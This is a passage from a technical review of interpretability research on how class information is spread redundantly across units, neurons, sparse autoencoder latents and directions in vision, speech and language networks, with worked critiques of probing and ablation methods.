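| ViT S-32 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The number of units that can be removed depends heavily on the task. ResNet50 can lose 90% of its units on CIFAR-10 but only 20% on Flowers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more units, which fits CIFAR-100 and Flowers. A task's overlap with ImageNet may also matter, since ImageNet has many classes for dog breeds and very few for flowers.

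For CIFAR-10, the shares in the table work out to between about 100 and 205 units for every network, although the layers range from 384 to 4,096 units. A wide layer therefore scores higher largely because the same number of units is a smaller share of it. Narrowing the layer raises the share needed. When Nanda and colleagues used a ResNet50 with only eight units in its last hidden layer, they needed more than 90% of them, which means all eight.

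Redundancy also depends on how a network was trained. A ResNet50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its images could lose far more units than an ordinary one. Vision transformers trained on the larger ImageNet-21k were more redundant than those trained on the usual ImageNet, though how much more depended on the task. Random subsets of units worked well even in a network trained to pack the most useful information into its first few units. Those first units did better than random ones only when the probe could use very few.

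A small loss in average accuracy can hide a large loss for one class. Suppose a classifier trained on the full layer gets 90% of the pictures right in each of ten classes. If a classifier trained on a subset of units gets every picture in one class wrong but still gets 90% right in the other nine, its average accuracy is 81%. That is nine tenths of the original, so the subset passes the test with δ = 0.9. Nanda and colleagues checked for this with the Gini index, which is 0 when every class has the same accuracy and rises as the accuracies become more unequal. In all their models and datasets, the index rose as they dropped units. The loss fell mainly on a few classes, so the discarded units mattered more for those classes than the average accuracy indicates.

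### Copies or many partial cues

Random subsets could work because the layer holds many copies of a few features, or because each unit holds a small part of the evidence and a few hundred units are enough. Nanda and colleagues describe redundancy as features being replicated in different parts of the layer, but their results fit either explanation.

One of their arguments rests on *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of units arrange the same pictures. In the network trained to resist deliberate changes, two random sets, each containing a tenth of the layer's units, had a CKA of about 0.8. In the ordinary ResNet50, two random sets containing a fifth of the units each reached a similar value. Copied units would produce such scores, but a layer without copies can too. In the randomly rotated, fully collapsed layer described earlier, where the means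 of ten classes span nine dimensions, two random sets of 50 of the 512 units would have a CKA of about 0.85.

Nanda and colleagues also compared random units with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. With more than about 20% of the units, a probe on random units did about as well as one on the same number of top components. They conclude that a random subset captures nearly as much variation as any set of that size could. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because both probes could be accurate if their inputs kept the few directions that separate the classes, even if they lost much of the other variation.

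Random mixtures of all the units did clearly worse than the same number of randomly chosen units. Mixtures and units would do equally well in the randomly rotated layer, so trained units are not just arbitrary directions. The mixtures may do worse because each one includes the unrelated variation of every unit, while a random subset leaves most of it out.

The best evidence that diffused redundancy does not consist of copies comes from training experiments. Nanda and colleagues trained one ResNet50 with a penalty on correlations between units, and eight more with dropout at rates from 0.1 to 0.8. They expected both methods to increase diffused redundancy by spreading information more widely, but the redundancy hardly changed. If it had consisted of copies, the penalty on correlations should have reduced it. But the penalty was light and may have left many correlations in place.

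### Faces from sixteen units

The evidence is clearer for a face-recognition network, because researchers measured its units individually as well as in subsets. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) studied a 101-layer network trained on 5.7 million pictures of 58,020 people. They tested its last hidden layer of 512 units on about 22,000 pictures of 3,531 people, drawing 50 random sets of units for each subset size.

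To test identification, they compared pairs of pictures by the similarity of their activations, without fitting a new classifier. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a pair showing one person scores higher than a pair showing two different people. Guessing gives 0.5. The full layer scored almost 1.0, and accuracy hardly fell until only 16 units were left. The table adds the squared discriminability d′² used in the theory section, calculated from each AUC by assuming that the similarity scores for both kinds of pair are normally distributed with equal spread.

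| Random units | AUC | d′² | d′² per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.42 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 5.41 | 0.34 |

Discriminability grows in proportion to the number of units, as it would if each unit added independent evidence. At this rate, 32 units would reach an AUC of 0.99, which is so close to the maximum of 1 that the AUC could barely rise even if the other 480 units added more evidence.

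Parde and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from correlations. Across all pictures, 95% of the correlations between two units were below 0.17 in absolute value. They reasoned that if the units held the same effective information, some of them should be highly correlated, so they took the weak correlations as a sign of non-redundant cues to identity. The weak correlations rule out copies but not redundancy in the wider sense, because almost any 16 units can still replace any other 16 with little loss of performance. The encoding is both distributed and redundant, like the hundred independent voters in the first section.

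Individual units are also quite informative here. On average, differences between people account for 69.1% of the variance in a unit's activation. A unit unrelated to identity would still score about 16%, because there are 3,531 people and so few pictures of each, but no unit scored below 65.7%.

Gender and viewpoint explain much less of each unit's variance, averaging 0.45% and 0.20%. Parde and colleagues fitted a new model for each and tested it on people who were not in the training set. With all 512 units, the gender classifier was right 91.1% of the time, and its accuracy declined steadily as they removed units. The viewpoint model's average error was 7.35 degrees with all the units. It needed nearly half of them to predict viewpoint accurately, and with 32 it did no better than chance.

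The gender result shows that units that are weak individually can classify accurately together. If gender explained 0.45% of the variance in each of 512 units, and their errors were independent, a classifier that combined them would be right about 94% of the time, which is close to the measured 91.1%.

A layer's redundancy also depends on the attribute being predicted. The same 512 units are highly redundant for identity but much less so for viewpoint.

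### Small sets of neurons in language models

Similar tests on language models began with BERT and XLNet, which date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) treated each of the 9,984 numbers in a model's 13 layer outputs as a neuron. They grouped neurons whose activations were correlated, kept one random neuron from each group and trained new classifiers on those. They could discard 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% in XLNet without lowering average accuracy across 11 language tasks.

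However, the grouping was loose. At the setting that gave these figures, it merged groups whose neurons had an average correlation of only about 0.3. One neuron then predicts about 9% of another's variance, so the discarded neurons were far from copies of the ones kept. Some of the stronger correlations also come from the design of the models, because much of a neuron's value passes through the running total to its counterpart in the next layer. With a stricter setting, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same layer or neighbouring ones.

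Dalvi and colleagues then ranked the neurons for each task by the weights of a linear classifier, and looked for the smallest top-ranked set that kept 97% of the full accuracy. In BERT, 10 neurons were enough to judge whether two questions mean the same, 30 to judge the sentiment of a sentence, 290 to label parts of speech, and 750 to divide sentences into phrases. The comparison between tasks is not quite even, because they had first trained the whole model on each sentence-level task, which may have concentrated the relevant information in a few neurons.

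They call all the other neurons redundant, but they explicitly include irrelevant ones in that term. A keep-only test cannot distinguish the two.

A removal test can separate these cases. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) describes one for distinguishing human-written text from text written by six language models. One probe was trained on 9,216 neurons, and a second, sparse probe selected the 53 to 92 most useful ones. Setting those neurons to their means lowered the first probe's accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the six language models, compared with 0.00 to 0.06 points for random sets of the same size. For text from the sixth, Cohere, accuracy fell by 1.06 points. For this task, then, the neurons outside the top 1% are enough for the full probe to keep nearly all its accuracy. BERT itself may not use the class information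 that its activations contain.

Tests on newer models also find information outside the top-ranked neurons. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) uses a language model's neurons to predict whether its answer is false. It compares sets of 4 to 256 top-ranked neurons with 250 random sets of each size, drawn from the same layers in the same proportions. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the top-ranked neurons did better than the average random set at every size and in every model, most clearly when the sets were small. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the Qwen model's top-ranked neurons had no advantage at any size.

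Text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models produce to represent whole passages, can be cut down in the same way. Takeshita and colleagues found in 2025 that removing up to half of the dimensions at random does little harm to classification or search, according to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026). In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), classifiers using embeddings from two recent models, gte-Qwen2 and SFR-2, lost very little accuracy when they could read only the first 8 dimensions, about 0.2% of the total. Classifiers using E5-large embeddings lost about 13 points with 128 dimensions, an eighth of the total, so redundancy differs greatly between models.

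### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its success may depend partly on the training data as well as on the units it reads. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) studied this problem in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, using probes for grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. If a set of neurons identifies each word but doesn't encode tense separately, a probe can still memorize that "walked" is past and "walks" is present, and then label either word correctly when it appears again.

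The usual check is a control task, in which the experimenter assigns each word a fixed random label and trains the probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. Its *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on tense and 90% on the random labels has a selectivity of only 5 percentage points. Low selectivity makes the probe's accuracy poor evidence that the network has computed the tense. The neurons can still carry class information, since a neuron that identifies the word reduces uncertainty about its tense.

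Wide layers raise a similar doubt. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe can read almost any smooth function of the input from a large enough collection of random non-linear features. Several hundred low-ranked units may therefore support an accurate probe just because they are several hundred different functions of the input. An untrained network of the same design is a useful control, because if a probe does as well on its units, training did not put the information there.

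A dense probe can combine weak cues from every unit it reads, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, so its accuracy does not show where the information is. Parde's gender classifier worked by combining cues in this way. One remedy is to limit the probe to a few units and keep lowering the limit. Another is to compare a ranked set with random sets of equal size, as *NeuroActiSep* does. In that comparison, the selected neurons outperformed random ones by less as the sets grew, as expected if larger random sets recovered part of the same signal from many weak neurons.

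### Testing the bottom of a ranking

None of this shows that low-ranked units carry class information, because a random subset usually includes some high-ranked ones. Suppose 20 of ResNet50's 2,048 units were exact copies of a yes-or-no class label and the other 2,028, about 99% of the layer, carried no information about it. A random 20% of the units would include at least one copy in about 99% of draws. Probes trained on random subsets would therefore almost always be perfect, and their accuracy would barely vary between draws.

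Random and bottom-ranked features also differ in real networks. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) examines models that classify a picture by comparing its embedding with those of the class names. Removing the directions identified as noise left ImageNet accuracy unchanged, while removing the same number of random directions usually reduced it.

What "bottom" means also depends on the ranking. When Parde and colleagues ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, identity was concentrated in roughly the first 150. Much of the information about gender lay between 150 and 200, and viewpoint was strongest between about 220 and 230. An experimenter who kept only the top 150 directions would identify people well but lose most of the layer's information about viewpoint.

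Three studies trained classifiers on low-ranked units alone: Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*; Antverg and Belinkov; and Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), *Neuron Empirical Gradient*. The table lists them alongside the other studies.

| Study | What the classifier read | Was the bottom tested alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | random units | no |
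| Parde and colleagues | random units; bands of directions ranked by variance | directions only |
| Dalvi and colleagues | top-ranked neurons; one neuron from each correlated group | no |
| *NeuroActiSep* | top-ranked neurons; random neurons | no |
| *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* | everything below the top 1% | no, the middle was included |
| Wang and colleagues | units that did not distinguish identities | yes |
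| Antverg and Belinkov | top-ranked, random and bottom-ranked neurons | yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | successive sets down a ranking | yes, through gradients |

Wang and colleagues found no identity information in the non-selective units of a VGG-16 network trained on faces. They showed the network 500 pictures of 50 celebrities, ten of each, and called a unit identity-selective if its average activation differed significantly between people. They then trained a support vector machine on each group of units in each layer. The classifiers trained on non-selective units could not tell the 50 people apart, even when both groups had the same number of units. They also failed on pictures of 50 different people. This second test was needed because units chosen for doing badly on one set of pictures would be expected to do badly on that set again.

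This is good evidence that the non-selective units carried little identity information, but it doesn't prove they carried none. With ten pictures per person, a unit counted as selective only if identity explained at least about 15% of its variance, and chance alone would give about 10%. Units with weak but real preferences could therefore have been counted as non-selective. The classifier also had only eight training pictures per person, far too few to combine many weak cues as Parde's gender classifier did with about 20,000 pictures.

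Wang and colleagues also set units to zero inside the network and retrained the classifiers. Zeroing 10% of the units in every convolutional layer did little harm, but zeroing 70% or more left the network unable to distinguish the people. That looks much worse than the losses ResNet50 tolerated in the experiments on diffused redundancy, but those experiments removed units from only one layer, while here the damage built up over 13. When Wang's team disabled 30% of the units in a single layer, later layers were affected only if that layer was the first.

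Some selective units were redundant with others. Disabling all the units that responded to one particular person left identification largely intact, and so did disabling all those that responded to several people. Disabling both kinds together did about as much damage as disabling 30% of all units at random.

Antverg and Belinkov tested the bottom of a ranking more directly. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in each of two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R, which have 768 neurons per layer. They ranked the neurons by three methods: the weights of a linear probe, selection by a Gaussian probe (which assumes normally distributed activations), and the difference between a neuron's average activations for different labels. They then trained both kinds of probe on neurons from the top of each ranking, from the bottom, and at random.

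In almost half of the combinations, top-ranked neurons always gave the best accuracy, followed by random ones and then bottom-ranked ones. So the rankings do tend to put informative neurons first. In the other combinations, one probe could do better with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the other probe did with its own top-ranked ones.

That result reflects the probes more than the neurons. In some cases, including most of the part-of-speech tasks, where memorising common words helps, the Gaussian probe beat the linear probe even with the lowest-ranked neurons, but it was also less selective. In other cases the Gaussian probe failed because the activations were not normally distributed, and the linear probe beat it with almost any neurons. The size of the sets also matters, because the top and bottom sets overlap once each contains more than half the layer. For example, the top 500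 and bottom 500 of 768 neurons have 232 in common.

Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model uses the neurons by shifting each neuron's activation from its average for one label towards its average for another, for example from masculine to feminine. Shifting the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 changed only the gender of the predicted word in 37% of cases. Shifting bottom-ranked neurons had no effect on the model's output. This is partly because, when neurons are ranked by the difference between these averages, the bottom-ranked neurons have the smallest differences, so the shift barely changes their activations.

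Zhao and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama2-7B, on 22 language tasks. They trained probes on successive sets of neurons, going down an importance ranking. Accuracy declined gradually, and probes trained on the least important neurons still did better than guessing. However, the probes' inputs were the gradients of the possible answers' probabilities, not the neurons' activations. The gradient of an answer's probability contains that probability as a factor. A neuron whose activation carries no class information can therefore have gradients that reveal which answer the rest of the network gives a high probability.

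## Removing a class from sparse autoencoder features and from directions

Most of the experiments so far disabled single units or trained classifiers on them. But one unit often responds to several unrelated things, so units may be a poor way to divide up a layer. Researchers therefore also look for a class in the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and in directions in activation space.

### How an SAE divides an activation

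An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. From an activation vector x, the encoder computes the latents

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The function σ sets most latents to zero. Latent i adds f_i × d_i to the rebuilt activation x̂, where d_i, the latent's output direction, is column i of W_dec. Row i of W_enc determines which inputs activate the latent. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few latents active, either by penalizing their total activation or by limiting how many can be active.

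The case for SAEs rests on *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains that an SAE should be able to recover these directions if only a few concepts are present at a time, and then reports where this fails.

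Suppose a layer has two units, and that cats add (1, 0) to its activation, dogs (0, 1) and trucks (0.6, 0.8). A prominent truck gives (1.2, 1.6), which could also be read as a cat and a dog. An SAE with one latent for each direction can rebuild this activation from the truck latent alone, at 2.0, or from the cat latent at 1.2 and the dog latent at 1.6. Training favours the truck latent because it needs fewer active latents and a smaller total activation. The cat latent must then be 0 on trucks, so the encoder computes it as max(0, x₁ − 0.75x₂), which is 1 for a cat and 0 for a truck. A latent's input weights can therefore point in a different direction from its output weights.

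To remove a latent, an experimenter sets it to zero and decodes the rest. Reconstruction is never perfect, even from all the latents, so the fair comparison is with that full reconstruction rather than the original activation.

### Counting latents in speech networks

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Whisper, a speech transcription model, and HuBERT, a model trained on unlabelled speech. The versions they analysed have 12 encoder layers of 768 units each. Each SAE has 6,144 latents, about 50 of which are active in each 20-millisecond frame of sound.

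Aparin and colleagues used four classification tasks: the speaker's gender, clean versus noisy speech, five accents, and five emotions. For each task, they ranked the latents by the *Fisher score*, which compares the squared difference between class means with the variance within classes. They removed latents in this order, rebuilt the activations from the remaining ones, and refitted the readout by training a new logistic regression on the rebuilt activations.

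When only the top latents were kept, accuracy levelled off at about 10 to 150 latents for the two-class tasks and 500 to 3,000 for the five-class tasks. When the top latents were removed, the class information disappeared completely only after about 2,000 were gone. In both tests, accuracy changed more slowly when latents were chosen at random than when they were chosen by rank.

For gender and noise, latents ranked well below the top 150 must therefore carry class information that a linear classifier can read. The evidence is weaker for accents and emotions, because the number of latents needed for full accuracy may be as large as the number that must be removed to erase the class. The two numbers also have different end points, as in Amjad and colleagues' layer, because the first is counted at full accuracy and the second at its complete loss.

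These tests may still underestimate the class information in low-ranked latents. A linear classifier with weights v on the rebuilt activation gives latent i the weight v·d_i, so the 768 numbers in v determine the weights of all 6,144 latents. A classifier trained directly on the latents can weight each one independently.

Aparin and colleagues trained such classifiers on HuBERT's last layer, using recordings of five people pronouncing letters of the alphabet. One or two top-ranked latents were enough to tell one vowel from the others with high accuracy, and so were one or two of HuBERT's own units. But erasing the letter "A" required removing 1,152 latents, about 19% of the total. The classifier still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% were removed, which suggests that the information about "A" is partly separate from the information about the other vowels.

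The figure of 1,152 depends heavily on the classifier, which was logistic regression without a penalty on the weights. With the software's standard squared penalty, removing 160 to 400 latents was enough to erase a vowel, fewer than the number of HuBERT's own units that had to be removed in the same test. The penalty most affects latents with small activations, because they need large weights to change the answer. Aparin and colleagues prefer the version without a penalty because it can use whatever information remains. They acknowledge that it converged poorly, because there were more latents than training recordings. With so few recordings, neither classifier could reliably combine thousands of weak cues, so the other 81% of the latents may still carry information about "A".

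Aparin and colleagues also contrast speech with text, citing work that removed concepts such as gender or occupation in text by disabling only tens of latents. They attribute the difference to the greater redundancy and distributed nature of speech. They may be right, but the choice of penalty alone changed their own count severalfold, so the studies are comparable only if they use the same classifier.

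### Copies or correlated cues

If the 1,152 latents were copies, they would fire on the same frames. For each pair of latents in the same SAE, Aparin and colleagues divided the number of frames on which both fire by the number on which at least one does. They call a latent a duplicate if this overlap exceeds 0.5 with at least one other latent. On recorded speech, 219 of HuBERT's final-layer latents and 230 of Whisper's were duplicates, less than 4% in each case. The shares were higher in Whisper's early layers, at about 13% for speech and 22% for music.

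This makes exact copies an unlikely explanation for the final-layer results. Several correlated cues explain them better, and Aparin and colleagues suggest that an accent shows in individual speech sounds, rhythm and intonation. But the measure is strict, because two latents that each fire on 1,000 frames count as duplicates only if they share at least 667 of them. If one latent fires on 300 frames and another fires on those same 300 plus 700 more, they don't count as duplicates.

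The measure also compares latents frame by frame, whereas gender and accent are properties of whole recordings. If one latent fires only on a speaker's vowels and another only on the same speaker's consonants, their overlap is zero. But if both fire at least once in every recording by a Scottish speaker and never in other recordings, either one identifies the accent perfectly, so they are fully redundant for classifying recordings.

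Training the SAE discourages duplicate latents. With a limit of about 50 active latents per frame, replacing two latents that always fire together with one that has their combined output frees a place for another latent. If a hundred units in the layer were copies of one another, the SAE could represent them all with a single latent. A low number of duplicate latents is therefore weak evidence about whether the layer contains duplicate units.

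Correlated latents also distort the counts, because the Fisher score rates each latent on its own. Suppose a classifier needs both vowels and rhythm to identify an accent. Fifty latents carry nearly the same evidence about the vowels, and one weaker latent carries the rhythm. The ranking puts the 50 vowel latents first, so the keep-only test needs all 51 latents, although one vowel latent and the rhythm latent would be enough. Erasing every trace of the accent also takes all 51. Because the two counts are equal, there appears to be no redundancy, even though 49 latents are redundant. This may partly explain why the five-class tasks seemed to need so many latents. A ranking that credited each latent only with what it adds to those above it would lower the keep-only count and widen the gap between the two counts.

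### Absorption

Some low-ranked latents carry class information because of how SAEs are trained. Chanin and colleagues found one such effect, which they call *absorption*, in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds released by others.

Their test class was the first letter of a word. On the word "short", an SAE could activate one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short". It needs one fewer active latent if it adds the "starts with S" direction to the output of the "short" latent and leaves the "starts with S" latent inactive on this word. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, this reduces the total activation from 2 to √2, or about 1.41, and the reconstruction stays perfect.

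Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a small model with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed the data so that concept 1 occurred only with concept 0, the latent for concept 0 stopped firing whenever concept 1 was present. The latent for concept 1 then output the sum of the two concepts' directions.

In an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most S words but not on "short", where a latent for the word itself fired instead. This second latent's output was about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along that direction. Setting the second latent to zero reduced the model's preference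 for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from its output, zeroing it had no significant effect.

Rankings put latents like this near the bottom. Suppose that one word in ten starts with S and one in a thousand is "short". A latent that fires only on "short" carries 0.0033 of the 0.47 bits needed to identify the S words. But if the general latent doesn't fire on that word, the low-ranked latent may be the only good evidence of its first letter. An experimenter who removes the general latent still has to find every latent that has absorbed the letter for a particular word. The information is distributed but not redundant, because a latent that fires only on "short" provides no useful evidence that "snake" starts with S.

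### Feature sharding

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, described another way an SAE can divide a concept. In *feature sharding*, several latents have nearly the same output direction but different input weights, and fire on different inputs. A concept such as colour might have one latent for each kind of context in which colour matters. Absorption instead leaves a gap in a general latent, and a more specific latent fills that gap.

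Zhang and Wang give an example from an SAE with about 65,000 latents for the small language model Pythia-160M. One latent fires on definite articles, such as "the", and another on possessives, such as "whose". Their output directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their input weights have one of only 0.21. In the test texts, the first fired 316 times, the second 57 times and both together only 7 times, an overlap of 0.019.

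To check that the two outputs do the same thing, Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations at places where neither latent was active. On average, the first direction raised the score of one chosen next word by 0.56 and the second raised it by 0.61. Their overall effects on the model's output were also very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.94.

The duplicate measure in *AudioSAE* would not count this pair, because it compares when latents fire and ignores their outputs. The two latents are not redundant in class information either. Usually only one of them fires on a given input, so when it is disabled, nothing else writes that direction. If an SAE splits a class into twenty contexts with a latent for each, full accuracy requires all twenty latents. The latents for rare contexts rank low even though each is essential in its own context.

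Sharding seems fairly common but not typical. Among pairs of latents with similar output directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate places in the text, and in another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly where the other also did.

Zhang and Wang also asked where in a ranking these similar pairs occur. They ranked latents by *dominance*, a latent's average share of the SAE's total activation, and called two latents redundant if the cosine similarity of their output directions was at least 0.7. Among more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents typically had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per latent as the average active latent. In 71.5% of the SAEs, this quarter had more than its share of redundant partners. This is evidence against the idea that near copies collect at the bottom of the ranking and the top latents are all distinct. An experimenter who disables a dominant latent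 may therefore leave another dominant one active with almost the same output direction.

Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but they measure only the size of a latent's activations, not its contribution to a class. A latent that fires strongly on every input is highly dominant but may carry no class information. Two latents can also have similar outputs without being interchangeable, as the articles and possessives show.

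### From one latent to a full probe

If absorption or sharding occurs, a single latent should do worse than a linear probe on the whole layer. Chanin and colleagues found this when detecting the first letters of words. They picked the latents whose input weights were most similar to the probe's, and these latents did worse than the probe in every SAE. Letter detectors in SAEs with few active latents tended to be right when they fired but missed many words, while those in SAEs with many active latents tended to miss fewer words but fire wrongly more often.

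Larger sets of latents can match the full SAE. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these errors from the latents, on three collections of noise and other sounds. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores.

| Latents used | MUSAN | FSD50K | WHAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
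| 100 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| All 6,144 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

On two of the three collections, the top 100 latents do as well as all 6,144. These latents also affect Whisper's later layers. When Aparin and colleagues shifted the 100 most predictive latents away from false detection, the average false detection rate fell from 37% to 11%, while Whisper's word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Because the experiment shifted latents rather than removing them, it doesn't show how many others carry the same information.

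A linear probe on the full layer remains a strong alternative to SAE latents. According to Aparin and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE latents had no advantage over linear probes in several classification tasks. Aparin and colleagues also describe SAEBench, a set of eight tests, including probes on small sets of latents, that Karvonen and colleagues ran on more than 200 SAEs. SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active latents did not always do better on practical tasks such as removing a concept.

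### Which latents add information beyond chance

With thousands of latents, some will correlate with any class by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with *knockoffs*, artificial variables that serve as a control. Each latent gets a knockoff with the same correlations to the other latents but no information about the class beyond what the real latents hold. A classifier then receives the real latents and the knockoffs together. If β_j is its weight on latent j and β̃_j its weight on the knockoff, the latent's score is

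W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

For a useless latent, W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores below −t therefore estimates how many useless latents score above t by luck. The method selects the latents with W_j ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number of W_j ≤ −t) / (number of W_j ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

so that on average no more than about 10% of the selected latents are false discoveries.

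Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and to 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The test included only the 512 latents with the highest average activation, out of the SAE's 32,768. The method selected 129 of them, about a quarter. Some of these fired on most sentences and others on only about 5%, so a latent can be informative without firing often.

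Enkhbayar concludes that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlations, but the method tests only whether a latent adds information about the class once the other 511 are known. Two exact copies of the class label would both fail this test, since neither adds anything to the other. The 383 rejected latents may therefore include many that carry class information redundantly. Others may carry class information too weak for the test to detect.

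Near copies also weaken the test for every other latent. One number sets how far all the knockoffs may differ from their originals, and it shrinks towards zero when any two latents are almost identical. The classifier then can't distinguish a real latent from its knockoff. The 10% limit is approximate because Enkhbayar built the knockoffs as if the latents were normally distributed, whereas SAE latents are often exactly zero.

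The study does not establish whether low-ranked latents carry class information. It tested only the most active 1.6% of latents, and high activation was a poor predictor of which latents add information.

### Aircraft parts

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested single latents in a ConvNeXt-Tiny network that classifies photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last feature stage represents each photograph as a 7 × 7 grid with 768 values at every position, and Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on these values.

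Sharma chose eight latents that responded mainly to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. For each latent, the tests used the 50 picture positions that activated it most. The table compares setting the latent to zero at all 49 positions with blurring the picture around its strongest position. The effects of setting a latent to zero are measured relative to a full reconstruction.

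| Intervention | Average drop in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the chosen latent | 0.098 | 0% |
| Disable a random latent | 0.000 | 0% |
| Blur a 3 × 3 region around the strongest position | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 × 3 region | 1.074 | 4.5% |

For three of the latents, the 50 strongest activations in this sample all came from a single family, such as the Boeing 747. Disabling even these latents changed no predictions. The correct class's score fell, so the classifier uses them slightly, but its predictions don't depend on any one of them. Self-repair is unlikely to explain this, because only average pooling and the final classification step follow this layer.

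Sharma takes the contrast with blurring as a sign that the evidence is distributed over several latents and positions. That is plausible, but blurring affects every latent that responds to the region, whereas zeroing affects only one. The comparison therefore shows that most of the evidence in the region lies outside the chosen latent, but not whether the other latents repeat its evidence or respond to other parts of the aircraft. Sharma proposes disabling groups of related latents next, which would help to answer this.

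### Removing a whole direction

*Amnesic probing* deletes directions to test whether a network relies on a property. Researchers train a probe for the property, delete the directions the probe uses, and measure how much worse the network's later layers perform. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions. They can delete the probe's directions with INLP or *LEACE*, both described earlier.

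The test keeps the readout fixed, so it shows what the network uses. Confirming that the property is gone requires a separate check with a new probe. In Jiang's sequence models, the property was still present after the removal.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared units and directions within a language model with 125 million parameters. The model has an unusual design in which some units compute explicit logical combinations such as "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separates common function words, such as "the", from content words. Disabling its output changed the model's next-word prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats. A change of 0.001 nats corresponds to a change of about 0.1% in the probability of the correct word.

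Oskin then deleted the whole direction that separates function words from content words in the first layer's output. This increased the loss 148 times as much as deleting a random direction of the same length. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Oskin concludes that training distributes each property over many units, so no single unit is necessary, and that experimenters who disable only single units will underestimate how much a network uses the property.

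The ratios support this only in part, because they don't show the absolute increase in loss. If deleting a random direction raises the loss by 0.00001 nats, an increase 148 times as large is still only about 0.0015 nats. The random control is also weak. Deleting a direction along which activations vary a lot will usually raise the loss more than deleting a random one, whatever the direction represents, so a control direction with equal variance would be fairer. The location of the damage is some evidence that the directions are specific. Deleting the sentence-boundary direction did 4.2 times as much damage at the relevant positions as elsewhere, but for function words the factor was only 1.6.

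Larger ablations in the same model also suggest that when some units are disabled, others can compensate. Disabling all the logical units in every layer at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from disabling them one layer at a time add up to about 3.5 nats. But disabling an equal number of ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the 5.16-nat increase isn't specific to logical units.

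### One class, several counts

The number of features that carry a class depends on the basis, the set of units, latents or directions into which the experimenter divides the layer. The theorem in *LEACE* implies that deleting one suitable direction from HuBERT's activations is enough to stop any linear classifier from predicting "A" with lower cross-entropy than a constant prediction, and that four are enough for five accents. Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 latents for the letter and about 2,000 for complete removal in their tasks.

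The basis also determines whether the encoding is redundant. For example, a layer might have a hundred units that each output 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and an SAE might split this information into one latent for cats indoors and another for cats outdoors. Each latent covers half the cats, and both have the same output direction. The table gives the number of features that a refitted classifier needs to make no mistakes, and the number that must be removed before it does no better than guessing.

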